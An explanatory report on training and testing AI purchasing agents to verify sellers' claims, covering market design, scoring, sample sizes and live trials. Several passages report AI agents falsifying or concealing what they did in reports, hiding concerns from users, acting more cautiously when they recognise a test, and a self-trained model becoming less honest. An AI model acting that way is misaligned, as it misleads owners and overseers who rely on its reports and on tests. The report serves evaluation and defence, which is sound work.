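In training, each check should be an action that costs money and takes time. An agent considering crop photographs might pay to relabel a sample, contact the photographer or ask its owner. Some checks should be worthless, such as requesting a certificate that comes only from the seller, so that the agent learns which sources are independent. The agent also needs practice in choosing what to test. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that Chu and Huang's models bought, 107 were of a partner they could not replace. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to detect misinformation, also rewards it for citing the right evidence. Training could likewise reward a purchasing agent for identifying the record that disproves a claim.

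Many of the honest sellers used in training should have few or no ratings. In Agent Bazaar's market, new Sybil identities start with a rating of 80%, while established honest sellers are rated close to 100%, and no honest newcomers seem to arrive later. A buyer trained there could learn to refuse any seller rated near 80%, which would shut out honest newcomers in a real market.

The sellers should also learn during training. Agent Bazaar's trained buyer faced only fixed copies of an untrained model, but a dishonest seller will look for a buyer's weaknesses, and buyers have many. For example, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that four reasoning models preferred a listing padded with invented features to an honest listing for the same product. Training a capable seller is not especially hard. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter seller earned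 a higher reward for profitable, rule-abiding bargaining than GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

These training opponents should be separate from any agent that the developer releases. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The trained model favoured sellers, closed fewer deals, became less honest as a seller and reduced the total gains from trade by up to 14% of the amount available. A trainer could keep earlier versions of the simulated sellers in the market so that the buyer can still handle old tricks.

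The penalty for a false dispute needs to be large enough to make it unprofitable. If a false dispute over a payment of 70 succeeds 20% of the time, it gains 14 on average, so a penalty of less than 14 leaves it profitable. False ratings need a penalty too, even when they cost the owner nothing.

The trainer should judge a dispute or rating by the evidence the agent had, because an honest agent can be wrong. Even a careful check of sampled labels will sometimes reject a dataset that meets the seller's claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* found a similar problem with penalizing sellers based on unreliable complaints. Every penalty it tested harmed honest sellers unless the penalty ignored a small amount of apparent misconduct.

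The training markets must also differ in how often claims are false. If 20% of claims were false in every market, always checking might be the best policy, and the agent would not learn when to skip a check. Some markets should have so few false claims that buying unchecked is best, and others so many that the agent should decline without paying for a check.

### Prompts, fixed rules and training

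Even varied training does not guarantee that a model learns when a check is worthwhile. *Calibrate-Then-Act* trained Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it had to guess from their names. The model could test one feature of the format or run its code to see whether it worked, and each action carried a penalty. The relative size of the two penalties varied throughout training, yet the trained model always tested before running any code, even when the penalty for running code was small.

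The model did better when its prompt included estimates of how likely each format was. These came from a much smaller model trained on past files. The table shows the average reward, which fell with every test and every run:

| | Without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| After training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Training raised the reward more than the estimates did, but the estimates made the model adjust its checking to the costs. In a simpler puzzle, the untrained model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to look inside them. It played perfectly 94% of the time when it was given the probability that each box held the prize, and 23% of the time when it wasn't. A purchasing agent may therefore need good estimates of how often particular claims are false as much as it needs training.

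A fixed procedure can also get more out of a model's existing abilities. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on ten shopping tasks based on real listings and scams, and on two other kinds of task. Malicious advice from another AI reduced the models' success rate on the shopping tasks by 46 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models could usually tell good ones from bad.

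Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative recovered 25 of those points. A fixed procedure with three separate model calls recovered 45. The first call extracted the recommended action, the second judged that action without seeing the persuasive text, and the third chose an action without any advice. A formula then combined the results. A purchasing agent could use the same method to have an offer judged by a call that doesn't see the seller's sales talk.

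Both remedies made the models worse at using good advice. Across all three kinds of task, the warning lowered success with a helpful adviser by about 16 points and the procedure by about 17. Robinson and colleagues tested each remedy with existing models, so their results don't show whether training would strike a better balance. *Agent Bazaar* doesn't settle this either, because it measured the prompt's effect on Gemini's purchases but the training's effect on Qwen's detection rate.

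Fixed purchasing rules are the easiest of the three for an owner to inspect, and a seller cannot persuade software to lift a spending limit. But sellers can adapt to a crude rule. If an agent checks only orders above $50, a dishonest seller can charge $49. A rule that suits one market may also be wasteful in another. In the file-reading experiment, the rules "always test first" and "always run code first" each worked well only at some prices.

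For now, the best arrangement is probably to combine ordinary software with a model. The software should enforce spending limits and a minimum rate of random checks, and supply estimates based on past purchases. The model can then decide which further checks are worthwhile, and training can improve that judgement. The limits should stay outside the model because an agent trained for profit might learn to ignore a rule that exists only in its prompt.

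## How to test verification behaviour

Developers can use training, prompts or fixed rules to make an agent verify sellers' claims, but someone still has to test whether it does. The test requires a market where the laboratory knows which claims are true, the agent can pay to check them, and a log records everything the agent does.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones, then sent agents to them on ordinary tasks such as booking a rental. Six models went through with the scam 11% to 35% of the time. But each scam site displayed a decisive warning sign before the agent could pay, so the test mostly measures whether agents act on evidence they are shown. It provides only limited evidence about whether they look for more. In 100 runs, two of the models were allowed to consult other websites,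 and neither did.

### Building the market

A laboratory could build a fuller test in seven steps.

1. Establish the truth before writing any listings. For crop photographs, the laboratory could start with labels that botanists have confirmed and corrupt a known share of them. It should store the truth where sellers cannot change it, and the checks should read from that record. In *BazaarBench*, Wang and colleagues kept a hidden record of each item's condition, but the buyer's inspection returned the quality value stored with the listing. They had to assume in a later audit that a real inspection would have exposed a false description.

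2. Write some of the listings in matched pairs. Both versions have the same text, price, preview and seller rating, and both promise that at least 95% of the labels are correct. One file has 4% errors and the other 40%. The agent sees the two versions in separate sessions and keeps no memory of the first.

3. Sell checks at stated prices, with error rates that the laboratory has measured. Relabelling 30 random photographs might cost 2 and relabelling 300 might cost 15. As in training, some checks should be useless. The price of the same check should vary between runs.

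4. Include claims that no check can settle, such as a statement that every patient consented. The laboratory decides how often these claims are true but gives the agent no way to find out. A good agent allows for the doubt or asks its owner. Some of these listings should compete with a more expensive audited dataset, so that the owner has a real choice.

5. Give many honest sellers no ratings. Some dishonest sellers should also be new, which makes a missing record a reason to check but not proof of fraud.

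6. Let the sellers adapt. After each round, the models playing dishonest sellers see which listings sold and rewrite the rest. The laboratory has to confirm that these models are willing to cheat. When Wang and colleagues told selling agents to exploit other traders, the share of their deals that completed with a missing or overstated item rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% for GPT-5.5. A buyer tested against GPT-5.5 would have faced a mostly honest market. Adaptive sellers also give every buyer a different set of listings, so the laboratory needs a fixed set as well for comparing agents.

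7. Give the agent an ordinary errand without mentioning fraud. When Wu and colleagues asked agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams. On errands, they stopped and warned the user only 75% of the time.

The matched pairs let the laboratory distinguish verification from general suspicion. An agent that never checks cannot tell the true version of a listing from the false one, so it will buy both equally often, apart from chance. The laboratory can therefore score an agent by subtracting the percentage of false versions it buys from the percentage of true versions it buys. An agent that always buys or always refuses scores zero. An agent that checks every listing, detects 90% of false versions and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones scores 95 − 10 = 85 points.

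ScamWorld's results show why matched pairs are useful. In 817 of the 1,700 cases that counted as detected scams, the agent stopped before the decisive evidence was on screen. It may have noticed something else or simply distrusted the site. Some of the fake trust signals appeared only on scam sites, so an agent could also have used those as clues. With matched pairs, an agent that stopped early would refuse the true version too and get no credit.

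### What to measure

Suppose a test has 40 matched pairs of offers, with one false offer in each pair, and 120 other honest offers. That makes 200 offers, 40 of them false. Every offer costs 70 and is worth 100 if its claim is true and nothing if it is false. As in the earlier example, a check costs 2, catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones.

An agent that refuses everything earns 0. One that buys everything earns 160 × 30 − 40 × 70 = 2,000. An agent that checks every offer and buys those that pass buys, on average, 152 honest offers and 4 false ones, so it earns an average of 152 × 30 − 4 × 70 − 200 × 2 = 3,880.

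The agent can do better if it has some idea which sellers are more likely to make false claims. Suppose 100 offers from established sellers include 2 false claims, and 100 from newcomers include 38. Checking the established sellers costs more than it saves, so the best policy is to buy from them without checking and check only the newcomers.

| Policy | False offers avoided | Money lost to false claims | Honest offers accepted | Total earned | Shortfall from the best policy |
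|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 4,101 |
| Refuse newcomers, buy the rest | 95% | 140 | 61% | 2,800 | 1,301 |
| Check everything | 90% | 280 | 95% | 3,880 | 221 |
| Check newcomers, buy the rest | 86% | 406 | 98% | 4,101 | 0 |
| Buy everything | 0% | 2,800 | 100% | 2,000 | 2,101 |

Scoring agents only on fraud avoidance or only on money lost to false claims would produce the same ranking, with the agent that refuses everything first and the best policy fourth. The laboratory should also report the share of honest offers each agent accepts, which shows whether an agent avoids fraud by refusing honest sellers. It should report this share separately for newcomers, because the agent in the second row accepts 61% of honest offers overall but none of the 62 from honest newcomers.

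The shortfall is the best single measure because it counts frauds, lost bargains and wasted checks in the same units. Testers know the probabilities in the laboratory, so they can calculate the best policy and, as in training, score each decision by its average result.

*Calibrate-Then-Act* similarly measures how models seek information when doing so is penalised. In one of its experiments, a model could answer a question from memory or look it up and take a score penalty. Always looking up the answer was correct 58% of the time, compared with 23% for never looking it up. After the penalty, however, always looking it up scored slightly worse, at 0.213 against 0.226. The experiment also varied the penalty and compared the model's choice with the best choice at each level. With its reasoning switched off, the model looked up almost everything, whatever the penalty.

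A purchasing test can expose these habits by changing only the price of a check. If 20% of claims are false and the agent knows nothing else about the sellers, the check in the example is worth up to 11.4, so the agent should buy it at 2 and skip it at 15.

Counting how often an agent makes the best choice is less informative, because some mistakes barely reduce its reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*'s three-box puzzle, a model that played perfectly only 23% of the time still earned 73% of the best policy's average reward.

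The test should also measure how accurate the agent's confidence is. Before each decision, the agent states the probability *f* that the claim is true. The laboratory sets *o* to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)² over all the claims, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

An agent that says 80% for all 200 offers scores 0.16, because its average is right but it doesn't distinguish between offers. An agent that checks every offer and reasons correctly from the result alone would say 97% after a pass and 18% after an alarm, and would score about 0.052. If it treated each result as certain, it would be completely wrong about 12 offers and score 0.06. The laboratory should ask for these probabilities directly, because agents don't always mention their doubts. Wu and colleagues examined 220 cases in which an agent had a specific concern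 and went ahead anyway. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its written responses.

### Ratings, disputes and reports

After each purchase, the agent should report to its owner, rate the seller and decide whether to file a dispute. The laboratory can then compare what the agent wrote with the log. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to separate falsification, concealment and equivocation from honest failure. An agent that relabelled 30 photographs and reported 300 has falsified its report. Leaving out a failed check is concealment, and overlooking a bad label is an honest failure.

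Testing how an agent handles disputes requires cases with a known right answer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) contains 112 customer-service cases in which a written rule settles the outcome. The customer is entitled to the requested remedy in 64 of them and not in the other 48. A purchasing test could put the agent on the customer's side of similar cases, then count the valid and invalid disputes it files.

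The test should also vary the agent's temptation to deceive. *DecepEval* (2026) pairs a neutral version of each case with one that adds an inducement to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive. In a test of refund disputes, the arbiter could examine the evidence carefully in one version and grant nearly every refund in the other. An honest agent would file the same disputes in both versions.

### How many listings are enough

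The 200-offer example is too small to compare good agents. Suppose one agent detects 88% of false claims and another 92%, the same gap as before and after training in *Agent Bazaar*. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't. Each agent then needs this many false listings:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.04² ≈ 880

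The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance, and 0.04 is the gap between them. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many listings. If a fifth of offers are false, getting 880 false listings takes 4,400 offers. With only 40 false listings per agent, the test would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 25 points.

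The laboratory needs fewer listings if it gives both agents the same ones, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. The same listings tend to be difficult for different agents, so comparing results listing by listing removes some of the noise. If the two agents' results had a correlation of 0.5, about 450 false listings would be enough.

These figures assume that the listings are independent. If the laboratory wrote 88 frauds and reworded each one ten times, an agent that fell for one version would probably fall for the others. Miller found that in a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct margin of error was three times the usual estimate. A fraud test with the same problem would need nine times as many listings. Running the same listing repeatedly averages out random variation in the agent's responses but adds no new frauds, so its benefit is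 limited.

Comparing many agents makes false positives more likely. Six agents form 15 pairs, so one pair may easily show a convincing difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this and calculates the sample size needed.

### When the agent recognises the test

Even a large test is misleading if agents behave differently in it than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of AI conversations came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, against 50% by chance. Of each company's models, the newest was the best at this.

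A purchasing agent that recognises a fraud test will probably become more careful. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to some errands, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. This cut the share of completed scams by 24 percentage points. Recognising the test could have the same effect as that warning, making the agent look safer than it would be in a real shop. The agent might instead become careless because the money isn't real, but there is less evidence for this. Telling agents their payments were real and irreversible changed that share by only about one point.

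A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models could recognise tests when asked, but they cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. An agent could therefore be reacting to a test without mentioning it.

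Li and colleagues recommend publishing how recognisable a test is alongside its results. The laboratory could also build the test's errands from real shopping requests and compare the agent's behaviour in the test with logs of its real use. The laboratory won't know which claims in the logs were false, but it can see how often the agent checked. If an agent checks 60% of offers in the test but only 20% of similar offers for its customers, the test has overstated the agent's caution.

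### Planted frauds that are too easy

Frauds invented for a test may be easier to spot than real ones. ScamWorld added the decisive warning sign to about half of its scam sites, based on documented scams, because the recovered copies lacked it. Many real frauds show no such sign before payment.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of software that detects false citations, sorts its fakes into three levels of difficulty. Checking only each reference's identifier caught 57% of fakes at the easiest level but 12% and 9% at the other two, so a single average would depend mainly on how many easy fakes the test contained. A purchasing test should likewise report detection rates separately for each level, from a serial number that doesn't exist to a genuine number copied from another item.

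A test can also contain too many frauds, which favours agents that would be a nuisance in an honest market. The laboratory should therefore repeat the test with different shares of false claims, perhaps 1%, 5% and 20%.

### When another model does the marking

Testers can work out most of the scores from the log, including what the agent bought, what it checked and how much it lost. Someone still has to read the reports and disputes, and laboratories often give this work to another language model.

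The judge's mistakes can badly distort the measured rate of misleading reports. Suppose 5% of an agent's reports are misleading, and the judge flags 90% of misleading reports but also 10% of honest ones. It will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of all reports, nearly three times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction. The laboratory subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which here gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%.

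The laboratory has to estimate both rates from reports that people have also marked. Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such reports in one example to get a margin of error of five points either way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections become unstable when the marked set is small, and that sharing one correction between models is risky if the judge makes different errors on each. For example, a judge might be more lenient towards reports in its own style, so people should mark a sample from every agent.

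The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ignoring both made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in its safety and ideology examples, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large. Agreement between several judges is weak evidence that they are right, because models often make the same mistakes. In ScamWorld, three other models each agreed with the main judge on 99% of responses, but the judge's agreement with people on 111 responses is better evidence that it was right.

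### From goods to data

Caution in one kind of task doesn't guarantee caution in another. Wu and colleagues' agents went through with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that buys used laptops safely may still be bad at buying data, which needs different checks.

The laboratory could test whether an agent verifies goods and data differently by giving it the same problem in both settings. A laptop and a labelled dataset could both cost 70, with the same chance of a false claim and a check of the same price and accuracy. If the agent checks the laptop but not the dataset, the difference comes from the setting, because the payoffs are the same. The laboratory should score goods and data separately, and should also separate claims that can be checked from those that cannot.

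### Comparing agents with people

Tests of agents alone don't show whether an owner would do better without one. DuBois and Guzman (2026), in *Pocket Expert or Placebo*, registered a trial that comes closer to answering this, planned for the first week of September 2026. About 100 people would choose second-hand electronics in a simulated shop, half with an AI assistant of their choice and half with no outside help. Ten hired scam experts would make the same kind of choices for comparison.

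Each consumer would complete nine tasks and pick one of five listings in each. The products are a Nintendo 3DS, a ThinkPad laptop and a Dell monitor. Each has 128 versions of its listing, which vary in warning signs such as urgent language, implausible discounts, poor photographs and requests to pay outside the platform. The trial would test whether the assistant makes people respond to these signs more like the experts do.

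This is a useful comparison, but it doesn't test verification. The benchmark is the experts' opinion of a listing, not the item's true condition, and buyers cannot pay for a check or decline all five offers. The assistant may also bring in outside information that the other group cannot use, so any benefit could come from that information instead of the model's judgement. The trial is also small. If people without help chose a listing with a particular warning sign 30% of the time, the trial could reliably detect only a fall to about 22% or lower, even if all 450 choices in each group were independent. They probably aren't, because each person makes nine of them.

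A laboratory could adapt the design by using claims it knows to be true or false, charging for checks and letting buyers decline every offer. It could then give the same offers to people alone, people with an agent, experts, and agents alone, and compare the results. ScamWorld has no human results, so we can't easily tell whether an agent that completes 11% of scams is worse than the person it would replace.

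### Small live trials

A simulated market cannot include every trick that real sellers use, so an agent that does well there should go on to trials with real goods. In the first stage, it could browse real listings and recommend purchases without being able to pay. A person would review its choices and record which claims it had proposed to check.

The next stage needs consenting sellers and small budgets. Project Deal is a good model. Anthropic ran four versions of its staff market at the same time, and participants exchanged goods based on only one. They rated the results of all four before learning which was real. A laboratory could use the same design to test several buying agents on a single item, such as a bicycle.

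The trial should include deliberately false claims, unlike Project Deal. An independent inspector would record each item's condition, and some sellers would agree to misdescribe their items. Owners would agree in advance that their agents might be deceived, and the laboratory would refund their losses afterwards. The laboratory should write the agents' instructions itself, because owners who know about the false claims might otherwise warn their agents. A budget of $100 per owner and a limit of $20 per purchase would keep losses small.

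The agent should buy from ordinary sellers, who have not agreed to take part in an experiment, only after the earlier stages. The laboratory shouldn't plant lies or file test disputes at this stage, but it can still assign agents at random. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) describes a registered study that uses random assignment to study bargaining on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Every buyer selects four listings for each type of product, and a computer randomly assigns each listing a different level of AI help. The plan is for 2,000 contacts with real sellers, but the study measures discounts, not whether the sellers told the truth. A trial of verification would also need an inspector to examine a random sample of the agents' purchases, including those nobody had complained about.

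Live trials will be too small to distinguish between similar agents. If a fifth of Project Deal's 186 sales had involved a false claim, there would have been about 37 false claims to catch. An agent that normally catches 90% of false claims could catch anywhere from about 80% to 100% of those 37. A trial of that size would still be large enough to reveal an agent that checked carefully in the simulation but stopped checking when it dealt with real people.
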